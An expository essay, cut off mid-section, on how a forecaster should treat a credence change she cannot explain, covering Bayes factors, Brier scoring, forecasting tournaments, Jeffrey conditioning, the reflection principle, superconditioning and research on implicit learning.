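# How a Forecaster Should Treat Belief Changes Whose Reasons Cannot Be Articulated

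## What an unexplained belief change is and how forecasts are judged

An unexplained shift is a change in the probability a person gives to a claim that the person can state no reason for. Suppose that in January a forecaster put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 (say, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity) at 5%. In June she comes back to the question and 10% feels right, though she can recall no new study and nobody has given her a new argument.

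Her probability has doubled to 10%, which would matter to anyone who spends money based on it. Whether she should record 10% depends on why her belief changed, which she does not know. However, she can work out how large the change was and what sort of evidence would have justified it.

### How big the shift is

A forecaster's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it, so if she is 80% confident, her credence is 0.8 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). Credences are awkward for measuring changes in belief, because the same five-point rise can require very different amounts of evidence. Weak evidence will take a person from 50% to 55%, but going from 0.1% to 5.1% takes very strong evidence.

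Odds fix this. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the new odds by the old gives 19/9, or about 2.1. That ratio is the Bayes factor. The statistician I. J. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, credits the term "factor" to Alan Turing, whom he assisted in wartime codebreaking, and points out an easy but important theorem about it:

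$$\text{Bayes factor}=\frac{\text{new odds}}{\text{old odds}}=\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid \text{claim false})}$$

So to justify her shift, the forecaster would need evidence about 2.1 times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A warning sign that appears in 42% of worlds heading for catastrophe and 20% of other worlds would be enough.

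It is often handier to take the natural logarithm of the odds, the log odds. Hers went from −2.94 to −2.20, a shift of 0.75. The same step of 0.75 would take someone else from 50% to 68%, or from 90% to 95%. The attraction of this scale is that independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The online reference Arbital's *Bayes' rule* has an example, in logarithms to base 2, about whether a person called Betty is coming to collect you. You start at even odds, which is 0, and then get three pieces of evidence worth −1, +2 and +1. The total is +2, which means odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. ("Independent" matters here. If two newspapers print the same rumour, adding both counts it twice.)

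The forecaster's move from 5% to 10%, a shift of 0.75 in natural log odds, is about 3.2 decibans, a unit Turing used to measure evidence that is based on logarithms to base 10. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change human intuition could perceive. Starting from 5%, that would be a move to between 5.6% and 6.2%. Good offers this as a remark, with no experiment behind it, but if he was roughly right, a person would notice a shift as large as the forecaster's. It is still not much evidence. The shift corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.1, and Harold Jeffreys's well-known scale for grading Bayes factors puts anything below about 3.2 in the class "barely worth mentioning". One decent clue, half noticed, could justify doubling a forecast from 5% to 10%, so the size of the shift is no reason to dismiss it.

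### Where it could have come from

A forecaster who cannot explain a belief change may be responding to tacit evidence, which is information that affects a person's judgment although they cannot put it into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Someone who reads about epidemics or arms control every day might conceivably develop a similar sense for trouble.

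The forecaster may instead have had a reason and forgotten it. People often keep a belief after they forget what convinced them. This poses a problem for theories of justified belief, which philosophers usually trace to Gilbert Harman's work in the 1980s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes a tired guest at a noisy party who hears that a new acquaintance comes from Santa Fe, forgets the remark at once, and is slightly puzzled to find that he believes it. Similarly, the forecaster may have read a sobering report in March. Unlike the nurses, she could have stated her reason at the time, and her notes or browser history might bring it back. But people also forget their reasons for doubt. If she learned in April that the report contained a serious mistake, then forgot the correction but stayed alarmed, her 10% rests on evidence she had good reason to reject.

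The other two possibilities involve no evidence. A bias is an influence, such as a gloomy month or a high number she happened to see before answering, that pushes judgments in a consistent direction unrelated to the evidence. Noise is variation with no consistent direction and no information in it, as when she says 7% on Tuesday and 11% on Thursday.

Noise can make judgments less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg of 29 clinicians who judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments, then tested both the clinician and the model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model's only advantage was that it applied the clinician's own weights in the same way every time, so the clinicians must have been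 losing accuracy through inconsistency.

In practice, bias and noise differ in how they respond to averaging. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that the average of twelve independent judgments has $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29, of the noise in one judgment, while a bias that all twelve share stays at full size. If the forecaster answered a dozen times during her gloomy month, her average would be steadier but just as gloomy. Noise also affects both forecasts in the shift, so January's 5% may have been the unusual one and June's 10% a return to what she usually thinks.

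### Why the forecaster cannot tell from inside

Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Klein, who studied experts whose intuitions work, expected to disagree but concluded that there is "no subjective marker" by which people can tell correct intuitions from those produced by a poor rule of thumb. Intuitive judgments come to mind on their own, usually one at a time, without awareness of the cues that prompted them. An answer can seem right both to a nurse who has recognised an infection and to a person whose estimate an irrelevant number has just raised. Kahneman and Klein report that people in experiments with such numbers confidently deny being affected by them. Noise is even harder to notice, because a forecaster sees only the answer she gave, not the ones she would have given on other days.

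Her confidence is not much help either. Confidence tends to depend on how consistent the information is, and weak evidence is very consistent when it is repetitive. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Even after figures from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value, he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

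Kahneman and Klein therefore advise setting the feeling itself aside and asking whether the environment contains regularities that a person could learn, and whether this person has had a proper chance to learn them. The nurses meet both conditions, but in Kahneman and Klein's view long-range political forecasters do not. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they call the task "simply impossible". Tournaments that began two years after their article give some reason to think this view is too pessimistic, at least for events months away. Understanding that evidence requires knowing how forecasts are scored.

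### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will. About one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains one day in ten, someone who says "10%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

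The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a yes-or-no question, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, give it as $2(1-f)^2$, where $f$ is the probability the forecaster put on the answer that turned out to be correct. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a noncommittal 50% earns 0.5. (Many people leave out the 2 at the front, and their scores run from 0 to 1.) Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. Here is what the two numbers in the example would earn:

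| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 1.805 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 1.620 |

Moving to 10% worsens the forecaster's score by 0.015 if the event doesn't occur and improves it by 0.185 if it does. The expected loss and gain are equal when the true chance is 7.5%, and 10% is the better forecast if the chance is higher than that.

Suppose she faces many questions like this, each with a true chance of 10%. Her average score would be 0.180 if she always said 10% and 0.185 if she always said 5%. Luck can easily hide a gap that small. She would need nearly 600 independent questions before the expected gap reached twice its standard error. She can therefore use scores to learn whether shifts of this kind improve her forecasts, but only after hundreds of outcomes, and the catastrophe question will provide only one, possibly not until 2100.

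Forecasting tournaments are a way of collecting outcomes in the hundreds. Organisers pose questions that will have a clear answer by a set date, let people revise their probabilities as news arrives, and score everybody. Between 2011 and 2015 the research agency of the US intelligence community, IARPA, had five university teams compete in this way on questions about elections, conflicts, pandemics and the like. The winner in all four years was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led. It gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, on about 500 questions. At the end of each season the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Had they merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average, but Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy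 of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that they stayed highly accurate year after year. Working in elite teams may have helped them, so this is not a clean measure of individual talent. It is hard to square with luck, though. (AI systems now compete as well. In a summer 2026 contest that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished statistically level.)

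The project's researchers trained some volunteers in probabilistic reasoning and put some in teams. Both steps improved accuracy, as did grouping the superforecasters together. The researchers expected the training to work by reducing biases. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that when they used a statistical model to divide the gains from all three measures between less bias, better information and less noise, more than half came from less noise. Ordinary forecasters' estimates therefore seem to contain a good deal of avoidable random variation, which makes noise a serious possibility whenever a forecast changes for no stated reason.

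People can learn to predict one-off political events when they get feedback soon enough. Nobody has had such feedback on forecasts of catastrophes by 2100. Superforecasters have estimated these risks, notably in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, but their track record comes from very different questions.

### Discount, audit or trust

In June, the forecaster can choose among three policies for her unexplained shift from 5% to 10%. She can trust the shift and write down 10%. She can discount it, keeping only part. The share kept is the fraction of the shift she retains, measured in log odds. If she keeps half, she ends up at 7.1%, slightly below the 7.5% midpoint because the shift is halved in log odds. If she keeps none, she returns to 5%. Or she can audit the shift, looking for its cause before she decides. If she finds the report she read in March, she can weigh it like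 any other evidence. If all she finds is a bad month, she has grounds to throw the shift out. If she finds nothing, she still has to choose how much to keep.

Each policy can go wrong. If she trusts noise, her forecast changes for no good reason, and if she discounts tacit evidence, she loses something she has really learned. An audit takes time and may leave her with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the change. The shift may also have more than one cause. If 0.30 of the 0.75 came from evidence and the rest from noise, the right share to keep would be 40%, which gives a forecast of 6.6%. She cannot observe that split, so she has to estimate it from what she knows about herself and the question.

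## What probability theory and epistemology say about change without stated evidence

The forecaster's credence was 5% in January and 10% in June, and she cannot state what she learned in between. The standard Bayesian rule for revising credences requires such a statement. Philosophers and statisticians have developed other rules for her situation, and some tests of whether a change like hers could count as learning.

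### Updating without a statement

Write $P_0$ for a person's credences before some experience and $P_1$ for her credences afterwards. If she learns a statement E and nothing more, conditioning makes her new credence in any claim H equal to her old credence in H given E:

$$P_1(H)=P_0(H\mid E)=\frac{P_0(H\text{ and }E)}{P_0(E)}$$

Since P(E | E) = 1, anyone who conditions on a statement E becomes certain of it. That is fine if E is "the report puts the risk at 12%", which the forecaster could check by reading the report, but in June she has no such statement to condition on.

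The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that people are in this position much of the time. His *Bayesianism with a Human Face* borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think the two about equally likely. As soon as you hear the voice, you are about 90% sure it's Gielgud. Definite features of the sound changed your mind, but you can't describe them, and you wouldn't recognise the correct, immensely long description if you saw it. Jeffrey's view is that you still have good reason to be fairly sure, and that it isn't irrational to be unable to say what that reason is. Your odds on Gielgud have gone from 1 to 9, a Bayes factor of 9, which is much stronger evidence than the forecaster would need to justify her shift.

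For such cases Jeffrey proposed a different rule in 1965. Take a list of possibilities $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ of which one and only one is true. An experience changes your credences in these without making you certain of any. Your new credence in any other claim H is then

$$P_1(H)=\sum_i P_1(E_i)\,P_0(H\mid E_i)$$

His best-known illustration is a piece of cloth that someone looks at by candlelight. Suppose a merchant wants to know whether the cloth comes from Lyon, which depends on its colour. The numbers here are illustrative:

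| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Chance of Lyon, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Blue | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Violet | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Before she looks, her credence that the cloth comes from Lyon is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 46%. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 64%. She can make this update without a sentence describing how the cloth looked.

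The last column must stay the same throughout, a requirement Jeffrey calls rigidity. If she also saw a weave by the candlelight that she associates with Lyon, her credence that a green cloth comes from Lyon would rise above 80%, and the calculation would be wrong. When rigidity holds, the formula follows from the ordinary laws of probability.

The forecaster can use Jeffrey updating to keep her other opinions in line with her 10%. Say she gives a 60% probability to governments signing an emergency treaty by 2050 if the world is heading for catastrophe, and 20% if it isn't. Her credence in the treaty should go from 22% to 24%. But the rule takes her 10% as given, so it can't help her decide whether she should have moved to 10%.

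She also needs to know whether her 10% already takes her earlier belief into account or measures only the strength of the new evidence. In an example from *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), an agent thinks that an object is red, blue or green with probability 1/5 each, or yellow with probability 2/5. A glimpse gives him 0.7 for "green or blue" and 0.3 for "red or yellow". Jeffrey's rule treats these as his new probabilities, so green and blue get 0.35 each, red gets 0.1 and yellow 0.2. A rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl treats them as the strength of the glimpse alone, which the agent must still combine with his earlier probabilities. Since he started with 0.4 on "green or blue", he ends up at 0.61.

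A forecaster who feels in June that 10% is right may have adjusted her January figure of 5%, or she may have formed a fresh impression without thinking about January. If the impression is fresh, replacing 5% with 10% would discard whatever the 5% was based on.

*Updating Probabilities* (2014) compares Jeffrey's rule with ordinary conditioning in a model that also describes how observations come about. The two agree only under a special condition that few interesting situations appear to meet. That condition could plausibly fail for what the forecaster reads. If newspapers print alarming findings and ignore reassuring ones, an impression she forms from the newspapers will be too gloomy unless she allows for the selection. She can hardly do that if she doesn't know where the impression came from.

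### Black boxes and the reflection principle

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the term "black box" for learning in which we know a person's credences before and after but not what happened in between. Jeffrey updating contains a small black box, since it leaves unexplained how the merchant's credence in green rose from 40% to 70%. The forecaster's whole shift is a black box. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, asks why anyone should think such changes come from new information and not from something arbitrary.

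Skyrms, Jeffrey and Huttegger have all looked for an answer in the reflection principle, which requires a person's current credence to equal the probability-weighted average of the credences she might hold later. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 5% in January, and she sees a 20% chance that it will be 10% in June. Her June credences in the other cases must then average 3.75%, because 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 5%. If she is certain her credence will be 10% in June, it should be 10% already.

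Bas van Fraassen, who named the principle in 1984, stated it in a stronger, conditional form. Her January credence in a catastrophe, conditional on her June credence being 10%, should also be 10%, and the same holds for every other value. She therefore doesn't need to state the evidence, because "my June credence is 10%" can stand in for whatever she learned.

A noisy credence can satisfy the average form of the principle while violating the conditional form. Suppose her June figure will be either 2% or 8%, chosen at random with equal chances. The average is 5%, so her January credence of 5% satisfies the average form. It violates the conditional form because learning that the random figure was 8% would give her no reason to move from 5%. If she is at 8% in June and knows the number was random, she violates the average form too, because she expects her next figure to average 5%. She can detect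 this by asking herself in June where she expects her forecast to be next month. If she expects it to be lower, she should lower it now.

Huttegger (2017), in *Reflection*, derives the principle in three ways for changes that come from learning. One derivation starts from accuracy, treating credences as estimates of what is true. Another starts from the idea that learning shouldn't be expected to make your decisions worse. The oldest uses bets, and Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets it out in general form. It applies to the forecaster as follows.

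Suppose that in January she sees a 20% chance that her credence in a catastrophe will be 10% in June, but her January credence in a catastrophe, conditional on reaching 10%, is only 6%. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her for $6 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale void unless she reaches 10%. If she does reach 10%, he sells her an identical ticket for $10, which she then considers fair. The tickets cancel out, so she loses $4 whether or not a catastrophe happens. The bookmaker also makes a side bet with her in January to cover the case where she doesn't reach 10%. He pays her $3.20 if she reaches it, and she pays him 80 cents if she doesn't, which is fair at a 20% chance. Together, the bets cost her 80 cents in every case.

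### How often a credence should double

The reflection principle also limits how often large rises in credence should happen. If a person always obeys it, the chance that her credence ever reaches k times its present value is at most 1 in k.

The proof is short. Let p be her present credence and q the chance that it will ever reach kp. Imagine that she freezes her forecast on the first day it gets there. Since her forecast on each day equals the average of what she expects next, freezing it doesn't change the average, so the final figures still average p. In a fraction q of cases the final figure is at least kp, and in the rest it is at least zero. Therefore

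$$p \;\ge\; q\times kp,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le \frac{1}{k}$$

Gamblers face the same limit. In an example from *Markov bound for super-martingales*, Alice takes $1 to a casino and repeatedly bets half of her money on a fair coin. The chance that she ever has $10 is at most 1 in 10.

For the move from 5% to 10%, k is 2, so the chance of ever making it should be at most one half, which is a very weak restriction. Suppose a sensible forecaster gives each of a thousand unrelated claims a 5% chance of being true, and evidence about each arrives in small steps until the answer is known. About fifty will turn out true, and her credence in each of those will pass through 10% on its way to 100%. Her credence in about 450 of the false ones will also reach 10% before falling to zero. About half of her 5% credences will therefore double at some point, so a single doubling doesn't indicate a mistake.

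Larger rises are more informative because they should be rarer. A credence of 5% should have at most a 1 in 5 chance of ever reaching 25%, and at most a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 50%. But a fall from 10% to 5% can have a probability of up to 95%, by the same argument applied to the chance that there is no catastrophe. A forecaster at 10% may therefore reasonably expect to end up lower, as long as a small chance of a big rise balances the likely fall.

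The bound covers the whole period until the question is settled, which here may be 2100. The chance of doubling in the five months from January to June should usually be much smaller, by an amount that depends on how fast relevant evidence comes in. The same property underlies a statistical test for forecasts that move too much, which a forecaster with many questions can use.

### Could a hidden statement explain the shift?

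Suppose that the forecaster did learn something, in a language she doesn't have. Could her shift then be ordinary conditioning after all? Diaconis and Zabell answered this in 1982. They asked when it is possible to add further statements to a person's stock, so that her new credences come from conditioning on one of them. The method goes by the name of superconditioning. It is possible if and only if there is some constant B such that, for every claim A,

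$$P_1(A)\le B\times P_0(A)$$

A change in credence can come from conditioning on a hidden statement only if there is a limit, B, to how many times larger any credence has become. The forecaster's credence in a catastrophe has doubled and her credence in no catastrophe has fallen from 95% to 90%, so B = 2 is enough. Suppose the hidden statement is true in every world that is heading for catastrophe and in 47% of the others. Its probability in January was one half, and conditioning on it raises her credence in a catastrophe from 5% to 10%. No statement with a higher January probability could have produced this change, which is the same 1 in k bound in a different form.

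Huttegger connects this with a suggestion from Skyrms about machines. An engineer may see a machine's probabilities shift in ways that fit no rule, even though every shift is conditioning in the machine's own code, which the engineer can't read. People might work similarly. The nurses who sensed infections in newborns before the blood tests came back could have been conditioning unconsciously on cues they couldn't put into words.

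Almost any shift meets the Diaconis and Zabell condition. When there are finitely many possibilities, a shift fails only if the forecaster now gives a positive probability to something she used to give zero. A move from 5% to 90% would pass, and so would a shift caused entirely by a run of bad weather. The theorem shows that some statement would have justified her shift, but not that she learned it or that it is true.

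In a 2024 extension, Huttegger considers all the credences that a person might end up with, rather than a single shift. He proves that the whole set can come from conditioning if and only if the starting credences are a weighted average of the later ones, where the weights are the probabilities of the hidden statements. This is the reflection principle again, except that the person needs no opinions about her own future credences.

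Whether the shift passes therefore depends on what the forecaster might have said in June as well as what she did say. If the possibilities were 3% and 10%, it passes, because weights of 5/7 and 2/7 give an average of 5%. If they were 6%, 8% and 10%, it fails, because no weighted average of them is 5%. If bad months push her up to 10% and good months leave her at 5%, the average is 5% only if bad months have a probability of zero, so a mood that pushes only one way can't pass as learning if it really happens. But if good months also pull her down to 2.5%, weights of 1/3 for gloom and 2/3 for cheer bring the average to 5%, and her moods pass.

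Huttegger applies the same idea to a person's possible credences at two different times. They can all come from one set of starting credences only if the range of possible averages at one time overlaps with the range at the other. Suppose the forecaster could have said anything from 3% to 6% in January and anything from 8% to 12% in June. Any average of the January credences is below any average of the June ones, so no starting opinion plus evidence could produce both. Whatever she said in January, she would have sold a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens for $7, and whatever she said in June, she would have bought it back at the same price.

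Huttegger treats the condition as necessary for learning but not sufficient, so a forecaster can use it to reject some shifts but never to certify one. In his example, someone will end up in one of two states of mind, and in each she will be 90% confident that she is in the other. Both states are plainly defective, yet the shift satisfies the condition if her starting credences are an average of the two.

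### When the force of an experience depends on what else you believe

Christensen's *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* raised a difficulty for Jeffrey updating that bears directly on auditing. How an experience should change your credences depends on what else you believe. Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain this dependence, because it applies only after the experience has already changed some of your credences. Jonathan Weisberg later gave a proof based on a related worry.

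Konek's *The Art of Learning* illustrates the problem with the example of a tingling arm. You have been reading for an hour while leaning on your left elbow. Before your arm starts to tingle, leaning on it has no bearing on whether you are about to have a heart attack. Then you feel the tingling and panic. If a stranger now remarks that you have been leaning on your elbow, that explains the tingling and should bring your credence in a heart attack back down. Philosophers call such a fact an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false.

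In the forecaster's case, the defeater is her bad month. In January, whether she would have a bad month was irrelevant to the risk of a catastrophe, so a bad month was equally probable given "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe". By June, her credence has risen from 5% to 10% for no stated reason, and learning that she has had a bad month should pull it back towards 5%. Jeffrey's rule, applied to those two possibilities, doesn't allow this. Rigidity keeps both conditional credences fixed, so a bad month is still equally probable given either possibility, and learning about it leaves her at 10% even though it caused the shift.

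Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong list of possibilities, one for which rigidity plainly fails. A finer list solves the problem. Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that she has and hasn't had a bad month, and that a bad month would account for the whole of her shift. She could then divide her credences like this:

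| | Bad month | No bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| No catastrophe | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Her overall probability is 10%. It goes back to 2.5/50, or 5%, if she discovers that she had a bad month, and rises to 7.5/50, or 15%, if she rules that out. If her 10% already allows for the possibility of a bad mood, an audit that clears her of it should push her above 10%. If she expects that an audit could only lower her figure, the figure is already too high.

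Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, also defends the Bayesian approach by pointing out how little it was meant to cover. An experience first changes some credences directly, and conditioning then carries the change through to the rest. The direct change can create a new connection, say between whether a bicycle is green and whether someone has slipped you a drug that distorts colours. The rules of probability don't settle what the direct change should be. Jeffrey was content with that. According to Konek, he thought that people learn the skill of turning perceptions into sensible credences in the laboratory or during their training, and that a general theory of rationality needn't describe it.

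Konek finds this unsatisfactory. He argues that almost any experience should create new defeaters, since there is nearly always some fact that would show your judgment was unreliable at the time. Rigidity would therefore almost never hold. As a replacement rule, he proposes a restricted form of superconditioning in which the effect of an experience depends explicitly on background beliefs. On any of these accounts, the forecaster needs an opinion about what might have caused her shift before she can judge how much weight it deserves.

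### Reasons to distrust a later self

The reflection principle has well-known exceptions, and Briggs collects six kinds. One example, originally from Christensen, is a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, you can predict your future credence, but you shouldn't adopt it now. Another example involves ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti tonight, and you know that a long time from now you will remember only that you have spaghetti for about one dinner in ten. Your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then be 10%, but that gives you no reason to doubt it now.

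The June forecaster might be in either position. A gloomy month would affect her beliefs as the drug does, but more mildly. If she read a correction to an alarming report in April and then forgot it, her January self would have no reason to defer to her June belief.

Some philosophers conclude that earlier and later credences don't have to fit together at all. Christensen compared a person who changes her mind to two people who disagree, neither of whom is being inconsistent. Briggs thinks this goes too far, since a person has to make plans and draw conclusions over time, and can't do so if her earlier and later selves are like strangers. Her own solution is to keep the principle but qualify it. You should defer to your future credence if you are certain that it will come from conditioning on true evidence. If you suspect that it won't, you should correct for the error you expect:

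$$P_0(A\mid \text{later credence is } r)=r-D_r$$

Here $D_r$ is the average amount by which you expect a later credence of r to exceed what your evidence will support. In one of Briggs's examples, a magician named Persi is so persuasive that you will believe whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he is guessing. Once he says "heads", you will be certain of heads, but the right credence is 95% (90% that he knows, plus half of the remaining 10%). So $D_r$ is 0.05.

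The forecaster can make the same calculation. Suppose that in January she had considered what it would mean to find herself at 10% in June for no reason she could state. She might have given a 60% chance that she would have tacit evidence supporting 10%, and a 40% chance that she would be in a bad mood and the evidence would still support 5%. The expected error is 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points, so the corrected forecast is 8%. The formula follows from the laws of probability, so the result is only as good as the 60% and 40% she puts in. But it turns a vague worry about her state of mind into a question about how often shifts like hers come from evidence.

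The bookmaker could take 80 cents from anyone who breaks the unqualified principle, but Briggs argues that his bets reveal self-doubt, which is a lesser fault than incoherence. The forecaster's January credences are consistent with each other. She loses money because she suspects she will misjudge things in June and has agreed to bet then anyway. Someone who knows she will take LSQ has the same problem, and believing now that she can fly wouldn't solve it.

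One of the six examples works the other way. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs says she should lower her credence now, provided she really expects the later evidence to be sound, even though it seems wrong to give up before that evidence arrives. Likewise, a forecaster who expects to find good reasons for alarm by June should be more alarmed in January, even though she can't yet say what they will be.

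### Whether a belief needs reasons one can state

All of this assumes that a forecaster can reasonably hold a credence without being able to defend it. Epistemologists disagree about whether that is so, and the disagreement matters most when the forecaster has looked for what caused the change and found nothing.

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people hardly ever keep track of their reasons and would clutter their minds if they tried. If you had to give up every belief whose justification you had forgotten, you would have to give up most of what you know. He preferred a weaker requirement, that you drop a belief when you conclude that your reasons for it were bad. On this view the forecaster can keep 10% even if she can't remember what persuaded her, unless she finds that it came from a report with a serious mistake. Harman's principle is less helpful in choosing between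 her two figures, because it lets people keep beliefs they already have, and in June she may have forgotten her reasons for 5% as well.

Laurence BonJour had a stricter view, which he defended in 1980 with the story of a clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is completely reliable for certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against his having it, or for or against such powers in general. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour held that Norman is irrational to believe this, because from his own point of view it is just a hunch. By that standard, the forecaster should stay at 5% until she has some reason to trust her hunches about catastrophe, even if they are in fact excellent.

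Reliabilists, by contrast, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows anything about the process. A simple version of this theory implies that Norman's belief is justified, so Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, had to address the case. One of his replies was that Norman should have reasoned that he had no grounds for thinking he was clairvoyant, which would have undermined the belief.

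The forecaster has more reason for suspicion than Norman, since she knows that nobody gets the feedback on global catastrophes that could train an intuition about them. A reliabilist who accepts Goldman's reply should therefore be wary of her 10%. Konek's histopathologist is in a much better position. She looks at stained cells and is fairly confident that they are a particular type of cancer, without knowing which features she is responding to. But she knows that she has been trained to do this, which gives her a reason to trust her judgment. BonJour could accept her belief too, since his objection to Norman's belief was that Norman had no reason to think himself reliable.

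That suggests the forecaster can use her shift without explaining it, by treating herself as an instrument. You can learn from a thermometer without knowing how it works, provided you know how accurate it has been. Roger White examined this idea in a 2009 article on treating oneself and others as thermometers, and was doubtful about it. When you have weighed the evidence for a claim, you can rely on that evidence, and it seems odd to set it aside and consult your own record as if you were somebody else. The objection is much weaker when the shift is unexplained, because the forecaster has no evidence in view and little else to go on but the shift itself.

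To use her alarm as evidence, she needs to know how much more often she would feel it in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If she would feel it in 25% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and in 20% of the others, the Bayes factor is 1.25, and she should go from 5% to 6.2%. A move to 10% would require a Bayes factor of 2.1. She has no record of her feelings in worlds heading for catastrophe, so she would have to estimate the Bayes factor from unexplained shifts on questions that have already resolved.

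## How people can learn something true without being able to say it

A hunch can be evidence because people can learn from many past cases without remembering them. Doctors' hunches about sick children are one of the few kinds for which researchers have counted how often the hunch occurs when something is wrong and how often it occurs when nothing is.

### Learning from repeated cues

Suppose a person keeps seeing the same cue, and each time soon finds out whether a certain event follows. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes a rule that most models of this kind of learning share. After each trial, the strength V with which the cue predicts the event becomes a weighted average of its old value and what just happened:

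$$V_{\text{new}}=(1-a)\,V_{\text{old}}+a\,x$$

Here x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a is the learning rate. Suppose a is 0.1 and the event follows the cue three times in four. Someone whose expectation starts at 0.5 will average about 0.66 after ten trials and 0.72 after twenty. The latest trial has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. Every past case still affects her expectation, although she may not remember any of them. She is left with only a stronger or weaker expectation, which she might experience as unease.

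Under this rule, people learn only when an outcome arrives, and they learn to predict whatever follows the cue. Someone who reads about bird flu every day and finds more alarming headlines the next morning is learning to predict headlines.

The standard laboratory example is the weather prediction task, which Barbara Knowlton and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. Participants see one, two or three of four tarot cards, guess whether an imaginary city will have rain or sunshine, and then find out. One card goes with rain 75% of the time and another goes with sunshine 75% of the time. Of the other two, one goes with rain and one with sunshine, but only 57% of the time. People begin at chance and improve to 70–80% correct, according to *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*.

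If rain and sunshine start out equally likely, a strong card has a Bayes factor of 3 and a weak one about 1.3. The forecaster's move from 5% to 10% corresponds to a factor of 2.1, between the two. If the cards were independent evidence, a perfect player would multiply their factors, so a strong and a weak card that both favor rain would give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

The task became famous through Knowlton's studies of patients. People with amnesia learned it normally, at least over the first 50 trials, but remembered little about it afterwards. *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* describes the opposite pattern in people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, who remembered the task well but were poor at learning it. Together, these results looked like good evidence that the brain has a separate system for learning habits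 without conscious memory.

Later researchers doubted that healthy people rely on such a system in this task. In *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022) gave 22 young adults a version with cartoon sea animals for cards, in which the strong cues were right 80% of the time and the weak ones 60%. Most participants relied mainly on the two strong cues and secondarily on the weak ones. When the two strong cues appeared together and cancelled out, a weak cue should have decided the answer, but it didn't affect what people chose. They seem to have used something like a rule of thumb, which a person could probably put into words, and to have left some of the weaker evidence unused. However, in an earlier analysis of the task, participants' descriptions of their strategies did not always match the strategies that best fitted their answers.

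### Whether the knowledge is really unconscious

The best-known claim that people make good choices before they know why comes from the Iowa gambling task. Players win or lose money by drawing cards from four decks. Two decks have large wins but lose an average of $250 over ten cards, and the other two have smaller wins but gain an average of $250 (*Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the payoffs). In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain what was wrong with them. The players' skin also reacted before they reached for a bad deck, which Bechara's group took to be an emotional warning that preceded knowledge.

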